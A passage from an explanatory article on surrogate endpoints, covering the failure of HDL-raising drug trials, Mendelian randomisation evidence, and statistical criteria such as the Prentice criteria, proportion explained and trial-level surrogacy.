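The table compares each trial's result with what the population studies would predict if HDL itself were protective. The prediction assumes that each extra 15 mg/dL of HDL multiplies the risk by 0.78, as in the pooled cohorts. For example, dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 12 mg/dL more than placebo, which gives a predicted relative risk of 0.78 raised to the power 12/15, or 0.82. The figure in brackets in the HDL column is roughly how much higher HDL ended up in the drug group than in the comparison group. The main events were heart attacks and coronary or cardiovascular deaths. Most trials also included strokes, and some included hospital stays or operations to reopen arteries.

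| Drug, trial and year of publication | Patients | HDL | LDL | Had a main event, drug v comparison | Relative risk found (95% interval) | Relative risk predicted from HDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE, 2007 | 15,067 | +72% (34 mg/dL) | −25% | 6.2% v 5.0% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) | 0.57 |
| Niacin, AIM-HIGH, 2011 | 3,414 | +25% (4 mg/dL) | −12% | 16.4% v 16.2% | 1.02 (0.87–1.21) | 0.94 |
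| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES, 2012 | 15,871 | +31 to 40% (12 mg/dL) | little change | 8.3% v 8.0% | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) | 0.82 |
| Niacin, HPS2-THRIVE, 2014 | 25,673 | +14% (6 mg/dL) | −16% | 13.2% v 13.7% | 0.96 (0.90–1.03) | 0.91 |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE, 2017 | 12,092 | +133% (58 mg/dL) | −31% | 12.9% v 12.8% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) | 0.38 |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL, 2017 | 30,449 | +104% (43 mg/dL) | −18% (all cholesterol outside HDL) | 10.8% v 11.8% | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) | 0.49 |

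The predictions for torcetrapib, evacetrapib and anacetrapib are uncertain because these drugs raised HDL far above the usual range, where the link with lower risk seems to level off. But the results fell far short of the predictions. For evacetrapib, the population studies predict 62% fewer events, while the most favourable value in the trial's confidence interval is 9% fewer.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer's torcetrapib was the first CETP drug to reach a large outcome trial. In that trial, ILLUMINATE, all patients took the statin atorvastatin and half also took torcetrapib. According to Patient Care Online, a Pfizer executive told investors in the week before the trial ended that the company was preparing to submit the drug for approval. On 1 December 2006, the trial's monitoring board counted 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among the others. Pfizer announced the next day that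 it was ending the whole programme (Pink Sheet, *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program*, 2006).

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported the full results a year later. The relative risk of death with torcetrapib was 1.58 (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. In a commentary on the trial, the lipid specialist Daniel Rader (2007) pointed out that aldosterone also inflames blood vessels and damages their lining, so he thought these effects had probably contributed to the deaths.

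*High-Density Lipoprotein* notes that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP to block. This effect therefore did not depend on blocking CETP, and supporters of the HDL hypothesis could reasonably blame the drug rather than the hypothesis.

It is less clear that these side effects caused the deaths. The patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than the others, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), which is evidence against blood pressure as the cause. Aldosterone, which lowers potassium, fits better, because deaths were more common among patients on torcetrapib whose potassium fell by more than the median. But *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib* (Barter, Rye and colleagues, 2012) found that the harm was confined to patients on the lowest dose of atorvastatin,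 which neither explanation obviously predicts. Researchers made all these comparisons after they knew the trial's result, and with so few deaths some patterns would appear by chance.

Even if the side effects explain the deaths, they also have to explain why the benefit never appeared. *High-Density Lipoprotein* estimates that the side effects would have had to raise mortality by about 125% to cancel the gains doctors expected from better cholesterol levels, and calls this highly unlikely. That estimate isn't valid because it adds percentages, but multiplying risk ratios leads to a similar conclusion. If the rise in HDL alone should have multiplied the risk of an event by 0.57, and the trial found a ratio of 1.25, something else must have multiplied the risk by about 2.2. That is nearly as large as the effect of encainide and flecainide on deaths in CAST.

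Scans of patients' arteries also did not support the theory. Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007), in *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*, used an ultrasound probe inside the coronary arteries of 1,188 patients. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 61% and lowered LDL by 20% but had no significant effect on plaque. HDL was supposed to prevent heart attacks by clearing plaque, so in this trial the mechanism seemed to fail at the plaque-clearing step.

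### The drugs without torcetrapib's side effects

After ILLUMINATE, Steven Nissen, a cardiologist who had studied torcetrapib, worried that blocking CETP might itself be toxic. Other companies kept developing drugs that blocked CETP without raising aldosterone. Their trials were a better test of the HDL hypothesis than torcetrapib's, because supporters of the hypothesis could not blame a known side effect if these drugs failed.

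Dalcetrapib is the purest test of HDL among these drugs because it raised HDL while barely changing LDL. The trial enrolled patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency. Their HDL stayed within the range that population studies had covered well, so the table's prediction of 18% fewer events involves no extrapolation. The monitoring board stopped the trial in 2012 because a benefit had become very unlikely. The largest reduction in events within the confidence interval was 7%.

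One objection is that HDL may protect healthy people more than people who already have heart disease. *Residual macrovascular risk in 2013* reports that in dal-OUTCOMES, patients on placebo who started with high HDL did no better than those who started with low HDL. If HDL did not predict events in these patients, there was little reason to expect that raising it would prevent them. That makes the dalcetrapib trial a weaker test of whether HDL protects healthy people, but it also undermines the main reason for giving the drug to people with heart disease, whom the companies intended to treat.

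Another objection was that dalcetrapib did not raise HDL enough. Evacetrapib more than doubled average HDL, from 45 to 104 mg/dL, and Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues expected their trial of it to be decisive (*Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, 2017). More than 96% of the patients were taking statins. After a median of 26 months on treatment, 779 patients on evacetrapib and 776 on placebo had had one of the main events the trial tracked. In one group 258 patients had heart attacks, and in the other 259 did.

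Fewer patients died of any cause on evacetrapib (231) than on placebo (276), and the difference just reached statistical significance. But the investigators had planned to treat such results as exploratory if the main result was negative, and the drug had no obvious way to save lives without reducing heart attacks or strokes. They concluded that a drug with a plausible mechanism and good effects on markers still needs a large outcome trial.

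Niacin, or vitamin B3, raises HDL without blocking CETP, and doctors had prescribed it for decades. In an early trial, niacin alone reduced non-fatal heart attacks in men with high LDL, according to *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction*. Two later trials added it to statins and found no significant benefit. *The Role of High-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol in 2022* objects that niacin raised HDL too little for a convincing test. This is certainly true of AIM-HIGH, in which HDL differed between the two groups by only about 4 mg/dL. The trial was far too small to detect the effect expected from that difference.

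HPS2-THRIVE was much larger and is harder to dismiss. Its patients took niacin with laropiprant, a drug that reduces the skin flushing niacin causes. Their HDL was 6 mg/dL higher than in the placebo group, and their LDL was 10 mg/dL lower. The result is compatible with the benefit expected from either change alone, but if both had protected patients, events should have fallen by about 14%, which is outside the trial's confidence interval. Niacin also had serious side effects, including bleeding, infections and new cases of diabetes, which may have offset some benefit.

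### Why anacetrapib's benefit is usually credited to LDL

REVEAL was twice as large as any earlier CETP trial and lasted about twice as long, with a median follow-up of 4.1 years. Anacetrapib reduced major coronary events (heart attacks, coronary deaths and operations to reopen arteries) by 9%, and patients taking it had 43 mg/dL more HDL than those on placebo. At first sight, this seems to support the HDL hypothesis after all.

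The size of anacetrapib's benefit suggests that it came from lowering LDL rather than raising HDL. *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*, the paper that set out the trial's design, notes that lowering LDL by about 40 mg/dL for four or five years reduces coronary events and strokes by about a fifth. Anacetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol, most of which is in LDL, by 17 mg/dL. By the same rule, that should multiply the risk by 0.8 raised to the power 17/40, or 0.91, which is what the trial found.

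So the fall in LDL can account for the whole benefit. One of REVEAL's investigators told Medical Xpress (2017) that the reduction was similar to that from other LDL-lowering drugs and that the large rise in HDL did not appear to have had much impact. The exact match is partly luck, because the trial's confidence interval is wide enough that HDL could have contributed a few percentage points, though nothing close to the halving of risk that the population studies predict.

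This explanation leaves unclear why evacetrapib did not prevent major coronary events. It seemed to lower LDL cholesterol even more than anacetrapib did, and Lincoff and colleagues thought that such a reduction should have prevented about 15% of these events. Part of the answer is that, as *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* explains, common laboratory methods overestimate how much these drugs lower LDL cholesterol.

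A better guide is apolipoprotein B, a protein found in LDL and the other particles that deposit cholesterol in arteries. Each particle has one molecule of it, so measuring the protein counts the particles. In ACCELERATE, LDL cholesterol fell by 31%, but apolipoprotein B fell by only 15.5%. The drug mostly reduced the amount of cholesterol in each LDL particle and removed rather few particles. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events by Lowering Apolipoprotein B Levels* argues that the benefit of CETP drugs depends on how many particles they remove.

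If evacetrapib's true benefit was closer to 9% than to 15%, ACCELERATE could easily have missed it. Its investigators designed it to detect a 13.5% reduction, and it ended after about two years of treatment, while anacetrapib took more than a year to show its full effect. If the two drugs worked equally well, the results of ACCELERATE and REVEAL would still differ this much by chance about 9% of the time. Lincoff and colleagues doubted that a longer trial would have helped, because statins show a benefit within months and outcomes in ACCELERATE's two groups never began to diverge. The explanation for evacetrapib's failure is therefore plausible but unproven.

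### What inherited differences show

Even a careful drug trial cannot isolate the effect of raising HDL, because every drug has other effects that might explain its success or failure. *Mendelian randomisation* uses inherited differences instead. Each parent has two copies of almost every gene and passes on one at random. If one version of a gene raises HDL, inheritance randomly assigns some people to a lifetime of higher HDL, much as a trial assigns patients to a drug.

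The method gives the right answer only if the gene variant changes the marker, carriers don't differ from other people for unrelated reasons such as ancestry, and the variant affects the disease only through the marker. The last condition is the hardest to check, because a gene can have direct effects just as a drug can. The CETP variants don't meet this condition when used to test HDL, because they also lower LDL.

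In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues published a study of a genetic variant that comes close to meeting the conditions. It affects an enzyme that breaks down HDL, and carriers have HDL about 5 mg/dL higher than other people but similar levels of other blood fats. The researchers expected, based on population studies, that carriers would have 13% lower odds of a heart attack. They compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not, and found an odds ratio of 0.99 for carriers, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11. An *odds ratio* is close to a relative risk when the disease is uncommon.

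They then combined 14 common variants that affect HDL alone. In population studies, a rise in HDL of one standard deviation (a typical difference between people) went with an odds ratio for heart attack of 0.62. The same rise due to the variants gave 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.26. This interval allows for a real benefit, but not one as large as the population studies suggest. When the same method was applied to LDL, variants that raised it increased the odds of a heart attack by more than the population studies predicted, so the method probably can detect effects of blood fats.

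If HDL does not protect the arteries, something else must explain why people with high HDL have fewer heart attacks. Exercise, smoking and body weight affect both HDL and heart disease, and triglyceride-rich particles in the blood may too. When someone has many of these particles, CETP moves more triglyceride into HDL and more cholesterol out of it, so HDL cholesterol falls. The particles can also deposit cholesterol in arteries. Low HDL may therefore be a sign of long exposure to them rather than a cause of heart disease. Researchers adjust for triglycerides, but levels vary so much from day to day that a single blood test is a poor measure of long-term exposure.

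In 2016, Paolo Zanoni and colleagues showed that high HDL can even accompany a higher risk of coronary disease. They examined the genes of people with extremely high HDL and found one who had two copies of a faulty variant of *SCARB1*, the gene for SR-BI, the receptor the liver normally uses to take cholesterol out of HDL. They then compared about 50,000 people with coronary disease and 88,000 without it. People with one copy of the variant had higher HDL and 79% higher odds of coronary disease. The variant is so rare that this estimate is based on few carriers, and the true figure could be much lower.

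HDL cholesterol measures how much cholesterol is in HDL particles at one moment, not how fast cholesterol is leaving the arteries. Using it to judge that removal is like judging a city's refuse service by the number of full lorries on its roads. The number might rise because the crews are collecting more rubbish, but it will also rise if the dump closes and the lorries have nowhere to unload. Similarly, a drug or a gene can raise HDL cholesterol by helping HDL particles pick up cholesterol faster or by blocking them from unloading it.

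### Does the function of HDL matter more than the amount?

Many defenders of HDL have accepted this point and now argue that doctors should measure what HDL does. In the usual test, of *cholesterol efflux capacity*, researchers load immune cells with cholesterol in a dish, add HDL from the patient's blood and measure how much cholesterol it removes. In a 2014 study of 2,924 adults in Dallas, Texas, Anand Rohatgi and colleagues found that those in the top quarter for efflux capacity had about a third of the cardiovascular risk of those in the bottom quarter, even after adjustment for HDL cholesterol.

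Cholesterol efflux capacity is a better marker than HDL cholesterol because it directly measures a step of the supposed mechanism. But the Dallas study shows only that it is a risk marker, and raising it may not prevent heart attacks. Patients who took evacetrapib in ACCELERATE had no fewer heart attacks, even though an earlier study had shown that the drug increased efflux capacity. Because of that earlier study, Lincoff and colleagues thought the extra HDL should have worked normally.

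Infusions of apolipoprotein A-I, the protein from which the body builds HDL, offer a more direct test because they supply new particles ready to collect cholesterol, without blocking any route to the liver. The promising pilot study of plaque had used a variant of this protein. HCPLive's *The HDL-C Conundrum* describes another product, CSL-111, which combined the protein from human plasma with a fat from soybeans. In its trial, CSL-111 did not shrink plaque significantly more than placebo did. The manufacturer then developed a new version, CSL112, which greatly increased efflux capacity for a few days after each infusion.

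The AEGIS-II trial, published by Michael Gibson and colleagues in 2024, tested CSL112 in 18,219 people who had just had a heart attack. They received four weekly infusions of the drug or a placebo. Over 90 days, 4.8% of the patients on CSL112 and 5.2% of those on placebo had another heart attack, had a stroke or died of cardiovascular disease. The relative risk was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.05, so the trial did not show a benefit.

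AEGIS-II is evidence against a large, quick benefit from improving efflux in people at high risk, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The confidence interval is compatible with 19% fewer events, and plaque that took decades to form may need more than a month of treatment. Defenders can also argue that HDL reduces inflammation and may protect arteries in other ways that efflux tests don't measure. These are fair replies, but they also let defenders keep the theory after its predictions have failed. Cardiologists defended antiarrhythmic drugs in much the same way before CAST. No one has yet found a measure of HDL function that predicts whether a treatment will prevent heart attacks.

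### What the obicetrapib trial can show

One CETP drug, obicetrapib, is still in a large outcome trial. The trial, PREVAIL, compares it with placebo in 9,541 people with cardiovascular disease whose LDL remains too high on other treatment. PREVAIL had not reported results by early November 2026, when NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) said it expected the result of an interim analysis in the first quarter of 2027. Unless it stops early, the trial should continue until the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*.

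NewAmsterdam Pharma no longer presents its drug obicetrapib as a way to raise HDL. Its summary of the science, *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), explicitly attributes the protection people get from low CETP activity to lower LDL rather than higher HDL. The European Commission approved obicetrapib in September 2026 based on trials that measured LDL, a marker with a far better record than HDL.

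There are early signs of a clinical benefit. MarketBeat reports that in one of the earlier trials, patients on obicetrapib had 21% fewer major cardiovascular events over a year. But chance could easily have produced much of that difference. The trial was designed to measure cholesterol, and ConsultantLive reports that only 123 participants had an event even when researchers pooled it with a second trial.

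The PREVAIL trial will reveal little about HDL if obicetrapib works. In the pooled trials, the drug raised HDL by 140% but also lowered LDL by 30 mg/dL more than placebo. By the rule used for anacetrapib, that fall in LDL alone should prevent about 15% of events, or fewer if the laboratory methods overstated it. LDL could therefore account for a reduction of around 15%. A much larger reduction might be partly due to HDL, but it might also be due to lipoprotein(a), another particle linked to heart disease, which obicetrapib lowers by about a third. A failure would be more informative, because the drug would have more than doubled HDL without preventing heart attacks.

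## What must hold before a marker can replace an outcome?

Most later work on surrogates builds on the definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989). Under this definition, a marker is a surrogate endpoint if a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect on the marker is also a valid test of whether it has any effect on the clinical outcome. So a treatment must change the outcome if it changes the marker, and must leave the outcome unchanged if it doesn't.

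The definition covers only whether there is an effect, not how large it is. Prentice thought a rule about size would be much harder to apply. He also tied the definition to the particular treatments a trial compares. Smoking habits could stand in for lung cancer in a comparison of two anti-smoking courses, but not in a trial of a pill meant to prevent cancer in people who go on smoking.

### The four criteria

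Checking the definition directly would take many trials, so statisticians use conditions they can check in a single trial. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) lists four such conditions, usually called the *Prentice criteria*. Let Z be the treatment, S the marker and T the outcome, and let f(T | Z) be the distribution of outcomes among patients on a given treatment.

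1. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the marker.
2. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the outcome.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the marker is associated with the outcome.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): among patients with the same marker value, the outcome does not depend on the treatment.

Prentice's paper relied on criteria 3 and 4. The other two make the check informative. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) point out in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* that a drug that changes neither the marker nor the outcome is consistent with the definition, but a trial of it can hardly show that the marker is a good surrogate. Any risk marker meets criterion 3. A surrogate must also meet criterion 4, which means that once we know a patient's marker value, knowing which treatment the patient took does not improve our prediction of the outcome.

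Meeting the criteria guarantees that a marker satisfies the definition only when the marker has two values, such as high and low. Buyse and Molenberghs gave a counterexample with three marker levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the event, whether or not they take the drug. Of 500 patients on placebo, 50 are at the lowest level, 300 in the middle and 150 at the highest. The corresponding numbers for 500 patients on the drug are 150, 100 and 250. The drug has changed the marker, yet each group has 280 events, because the events avoided by moving some patients down equal those added by moving others up. Prentice excluded such exact cancellation by assumption and thought it would rarely matter.

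### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a trial gives 1,000 patients a placebo and 1,000 patients a drug. A low marker is the healthy result, and 20% of patients have one on placebo, compared with 90% on the drug. Two different drugs could change the marker by exactly this amount. The clean drug does nothing else, while the toxic drug also adds five percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

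| | Patients with a low marker | Patients with a high marker | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 200, of whom 3% die | 800, of whom 5% die | 6 + 40 = 46 |
| Clean drug | 900, of whom 3% die | 100, of whom 5% die | 27 + 5 = 32 |
| Toxic drug | 900, of whom 8% die | 100, of whom 10% die | 72 + 10 = 82 |

The clean drug meets all four criteria. Patients with a low marker have a 3% risk of death whether they take the drug or placebo, and patients with a high marker have a 5% risk on either. The drug cuts the death rate from 4.6% to 3.2% only by moving patients from the high group to the low one.

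With the toxic drug, deaths rise to 8.2% although the marker improves just as much. Within each treatment group, patients with a low marker still die less often than those with a high one, so a doctor who looked only at treated patients would not notice the harm. Statisticians call this combination the *surrogate paradox*. Criterion 4 fails because a patient with a low marker has an 8% risk of death on the drug but 3% on placebo.

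The example also shows that even a small direct effect can matter. Improving the marker lowers risk by 1.4 percentage points, from 4.6% to 3.2%. A drug that also directly added 1.4 points to everyone's risk would greatly improve the marker but leave their overall risk unchanged.

### Which criterion did CAST violate?

In CAST, extra heartbeats failed criterion 4 as a marker for death. The other three criteria held, because the drugs suppressed extra beats and changed the death rate, and cardiologists already knew that patients with many extra beats died more often. Treated patients had far fewer extra beats than placebo patients but died about two and a half times as often. If a given number of extra beats had meant the same risk in both groups, the treated patients would have died less often. At least some of them must therefore have been at higher risk than placebo patients with the same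 number of extra beats.

Prentice's definition alone would not have ruled out extra heartbeats as a surrogate in CAST. It requires a treatment to affect either both the marker and the outcome or neither, but it does not specify the direction of the effects. Encainide and flecainide affected both, reducing extra heartbeats and increasing deaths.

Criterion 4 can fail for several reasons. In CAST, the cause was probably a direct effect of the drugs on mortality. The criterion can also fail when an intervention has no direct effect on the outcome, as when smokers scrub the stains off their fingers. Scrubbing doesn't change their risk of lung cancer, so among people with clean fingers, those who scrubbed get more lung cancer than those who never had stains.

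Dalcetrapib failed in another way. It raised HDL without changing the rate of heart attacks, which violates criterion 2 and the definition itself. HDL may also have failed criterion 3, which Buyse and colleagues expected any sensible surrogate to satisfy, because it did not predict events among placebo patients in the dalcetrapib trial.

### Why criterion 4 is hard to meet

Prentice illustrated the difficulty with breast cancer screening. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by how many women developed advanced breast cancer, instead of waiting for deaths. The two are closely linked, but criterion 4 must hold both for women diagnosed with advanced cancer and for women without that diagnosis. Among women without the diagnosis, screening must make no difference to deaths from breast cancer, so the definition of "advanced" has to cover nearly every cancer that might kill. Among women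 with the diagnosis, screening must also make no difference to these deaths, so the definition has to be narrow enough that early detection within the category no longer helps. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

A marker can also fail because of timing. The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial changed its participants' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but Prentice noted that the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease did not appear. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring its full benefit and may never undo earlier damage. If so, a single cholesterol measurement fails criterion 4 even if the treatment has no side effects, because a man whose cholesterol fell last year does not have the same arteries as a man whose cholesterol was always low. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about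 how many markers would qualify.

### What a trial can and cannot show about the criteria

Researchers can check criterion 1 without waiting for outcomes, but not the other three. Criterion 2 also requires the treatment to have a detectable effect on the outcome, and researchers who detect one have already answered the question they wanted a surrogate for. Buyse and colleagues ran into this problem with two large trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. Adding a third drug to the standard two delayed the cancer's growth (P = 0.013), but its effect on survival was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.079, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Strictly speaking, the time until the cancer grew therefore failed as a surrogate for survival, however closely the two were linked.

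Criterion 4 is also hard to confirm, because it requires that the treatment have no effect left after adjustment for the marker. If researchers take "not significant" to mean "no effect", almost any marker will pass in a small enough trial. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, examined a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 men followed for an average of 7.4 years. The drug reduced the odds of a heart attack or coronary death by 23%. After adjustment for each man's cholesterol a year into the trial, the reduction was 12% and no longer statistically significant. Cholesterol would therefore have passed, although about half of the drug's apparent effect was still unexplained.

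Even a good marker can fail to account for a drug's whole effect. Freedman and colleagues gave three reasons why this might happen with cholesterol in this trial. Total cholesterol may be only a proxy for the type that does the damage, one reading cannot represent levels over seven years, and cholesterol varies from day to day. Each of these would leave part of the effect unexplained even if the drug worked entirely by lowering cholesterol.

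Adjusting for the marker can also mislead. Randomisation makes the treatment groups alike, but patients with the same marker value may still differ between groups. In another invented trial, half the patients are frail and half are robust. The risk of death is 6% for frail patients and 2% for robust ones, and the drug does not change either. On placebo, only the robust patients have a low marker, but on the drug everyone does. Among patients with a low marker, 2% die on placebo, because all of them are robust, and 4% die on the drug, because half of them are frail. An analyst who adjusts for the marker will wrongly conclude that the drug doubles the risk of death through some route other than the marker.

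In this trial, criterion 4 rightly rejects the marker, but the apparent direct harm comes from bias, and in other circumstances the same bias could hide a real harm. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) stresses that randomising the treatment cannot remove common causes of the marker and the outcome, so researchers have to measure those causes or assume there are none.

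### Why a marker that works for one drug may fail for the next

Suppose researchers had tested the clean drug first. The marker would have met every criterion. In a later trial of the toxic drug, it would have improved by the same amount, so the researchers could not have detected from the marker data that the second drug was killing people.

Buyse and Molenberghs warn that anyone who uses a validated marker to test a new drug assumes that the relationships between treatment, marker and outcome will stay the same. They consider this assumption most doubtful when the new drug works very differently from earlier ones. The relationships may also differ between patients given the same drug. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) cites evidence from cancer research that a marker can be informative for patients on average but much less so for those whose tumours have a particular molecular profile.

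Requiring a separate validation for every new drug would defeat the purpose of a surrogate. Prentice thought that a definition of advanced breast cancer that worked for one screening programme might work for similar programmes, and Freedman and colleagues would accept a marker for other treatments that act through the same pathway. But judging whether a new drug acts only through that pathway requires an argument about mechanism, which is the kind of argument that failed in CAST. Even after a successful validation, then, using the marker for a new drug depends partly on such an argument.

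### How much of the effect does the marker explain?

Because nobody can prove that the remaining effect is zero, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the total effect the marker accounts for. If β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β_S is its effect after adjustment for the marker, the *proportion explained* is

PE = 1 − β_S ÷ β

If a marker accounts for all of a treatment's effect on the outcome, the effect that remains after adjusting for the marker (β_S) is zero and the proportion explained (PE) is 1. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a marker if the lower end of the confidence interval for PE was above a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75. For cholesterol in the cholestyramine trial, PE was estimated at 0.50, with an interval from 0.07 to 5.91.

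A proportion of 5.91 makes no sense, and a lack of data is only part of the reason. The clean drug in the worked example prevents 14 deaths per 1,000, and none of this effect remains after adjustment for the marker, so its PE is 1. The toxic drug causes 36 extra deaths per 1,000 overall but 50 extra among patients with the same marker value, so its PE is 1 − 50/36, or −0.39. A slightly toxic drug that changed the marker in the same way would also prevent 14 deaths per 1,000 through the marker. If it caused 4 in another way, it would prevent 10 overall, and its PE would be 1 + 4/10, or 1.4.

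The true proportion explained (PE) is below 0 or above 1 whenever the direct effect and the effect through the marker work in opposite directions. In these cases the surrogate makes a drug look better or worse than it is, so PE can't be read as a proportion where it matters most. In the ovarian cancer trials, Buyse and colleagues calculated a PE of 1.34, because the third drug's apparent effect on survival changed from slightly helpful to slightly harmful after adjustment for the marker. The interval ran from 0.73 to 1.95, so the value above 1 could easily be due to chance.

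The share of an effect that a marker explains also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which a marker explains 50% of an effect measured in log odds and 73% of the same effect measured in excess odds.

To calculate PE, researchers need a randomised trial that recorded the treatment, the marker and the outcome for every patient. The estimated effect on the outcome must also be at least four times its *standard error*, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth. The cholestyramine result was about twice its standard error. Even at four times, researchers would have at best about a 92% chance of showing that a perfect marker explained more than half of the effect, and a 25% chance of showing that it explained more than three-quarters. Few trials produce such a clear result, and when one does, there is little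 need for a surrogate.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing the proportion explained with the association between the marker and the outcome among patients on the same treatment, and the *relative effect*, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the marker. Researchers could multiply a treatment's effect on the marker by this ratio to predict its effect on the outcome. In a trial of interferon for an eye disease, with loss of vision at six months as the marker for a larger loss at one year, the relative effect was 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 3.15. A single trial also cannot show whether the relative effect would be the same in another trial.

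Buyse and colleagues therefore extended the method to many trials. For each trial i, they estimate the effect on the marker, α_i, and the effect on the outcome, β_i. Plotted on a graph, each trial is one point. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can read off a prediction for a new trial that has measured only the marker. In the simplest version, the measure of *trial-level surrogacy* is

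R² = Cov(α, β)² ÷ [Var(α) × Var(β)]

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that treatment effects on the marker predict. It is 1 if the points representing the trials all lie exactly on a line, and 0 if the marker effects do not help predict the outcome effects at all. A separate R² measures how well the marker predicts the outcomes of individual patients within a trial. A marker can do well on this individual-level measure and badly on the trial-level one.

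Buyse and colleagues evaluated the time until ovarian cancer grows as a surrogate for survival and found a trial-level R² of 0.94. They had only four trials, so they treated the hospitals in the two largest as separate trials, which gave them 50 data points. Some hospitals had very few patients, so chance differences between patients would push the estimated treatment effects on tumour growth and survival in the same direction and inflate the R². A model that allows for this gave an R² of 0.95, but with a standard error of about 0.1 instead of 0.02. All 50 points also came from comparisons of the same two drug combinations, so they provide little evidence about a drug that works differently.

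In the eye disease trial, average vision at six months was a poor surrogate for average vision at one year (trial-level R² of 0.69 across 36 centres), even though both were the same measurement in the same patients.

Across the six large trials of HDL-raising drugs, a regression of log relative risk on the rise in HDL gives an R² below 0.01, or about 0.09 if we exclude torcetrapib. Six trials of quite different drugs are too few for a reliable estimate, but we see no sign that a larger rise in HDL goes with a larger benefit.

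Trial-level surrogacy does not require the marker to account for a drug's whole effect on the outcome. If every drug in a class had the same direct effect, the line relating effects on the marker to effects on the outcome would only shift up or down. Predictions for another drug of that class would still be good, but they would be wrong for a drug with a new side effect.

Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, put the result in a more usable form. For any effect on the marker, the line predicts an effect on the outcome, with a range of uncertainty. The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the marker for which that range excludes zero. The 7.1 mm Hg figure for blood pressure and stroke is one such threshold. If the points are widely scattered, the threshold may be too large for any drug to reach, or may not exist, as with blood pressure and deaths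 from all causes.

To test whether a marker can replace an outcome, researchers need a set of randomised trials that all measured both, preferably with records for each patient. The trials' results must also differ enough to reveal a pattern. When Buyse and colleagues simulated sets of ten small trials with little real difference between them, their fitting procedure failed more than half the time.

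### Principal surrogacy

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed another approach to deal with the bias that comes from adjusting for a marker measured after treatment. They classify each patient by the marker value the patient would have on placebo and the value the patient would have on the drug. The treatment cannot change a patient's class, so a comparison within a class is as fair as the original randomisation. A marker is a *principal surrogate* if the drug has no effect on the outcome in patients whose marker it would not change.

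In the worked example, suppose neither drug ever raises the marker. Then, of every 1,000 patients, 200 would have a low marker with or without the drug, 100 would have a high marker with or without it, and the drug would move the other 700 from high to low. Principal surrogacy requires that the drug not change the death rate in either of the first two groups. The clean drug meets this requirement, but the toxic drug fails it because it adds five percentage points to the risk of death even in patients whose marker it doesn't change.

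No patient takes both the drug and the placebo at once, so researchers cannot tell which of the 900 patients with a low marker on the drug are the 200 who would have had one anyway. They have to predict the marker value each patient would have had on the other treatment from measurements taken before treatment, or make assumptions about it, and they also need outcomes from both groups. Margueritte and colleagues show that even infinitely many randomised trials could not reveal how a treatment's effects on the marker and on the outcome are related in individual people. They also note that most published definitions of a surrogate depend on quantities that data cannot determine.

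### When nobody has observed the outcome

None of these methods works without outcomes. Suppose that several trials measure the marker in every patient and no patient has the event. Criterion 1 can still hold, because it requires only that the treatment change the marker. Criteria 2 and 3 cannot, because they require the event rate to differ between groups, and it is zero in all of them. Criterion 4 holds because the rate is zero on either treatment at every marker value, but it would also hold for a useless marker. The proportion explained and the trial-level R² both require dividing zero by zero, because the treatment effect on the outcome is zero in every trial. The threshold effect cannot be calculated without a fitted line, and principal surrogacy has only death rates of zero to compare.

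This requirement also applies to machine learning predictions. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) describes how researchers can use an AI model's predictions in place of outcomes that are expensive to collect, such as human judgements of a text. To correct the predictions, the method needs a sample of cases in which somebody observed the true outcome.

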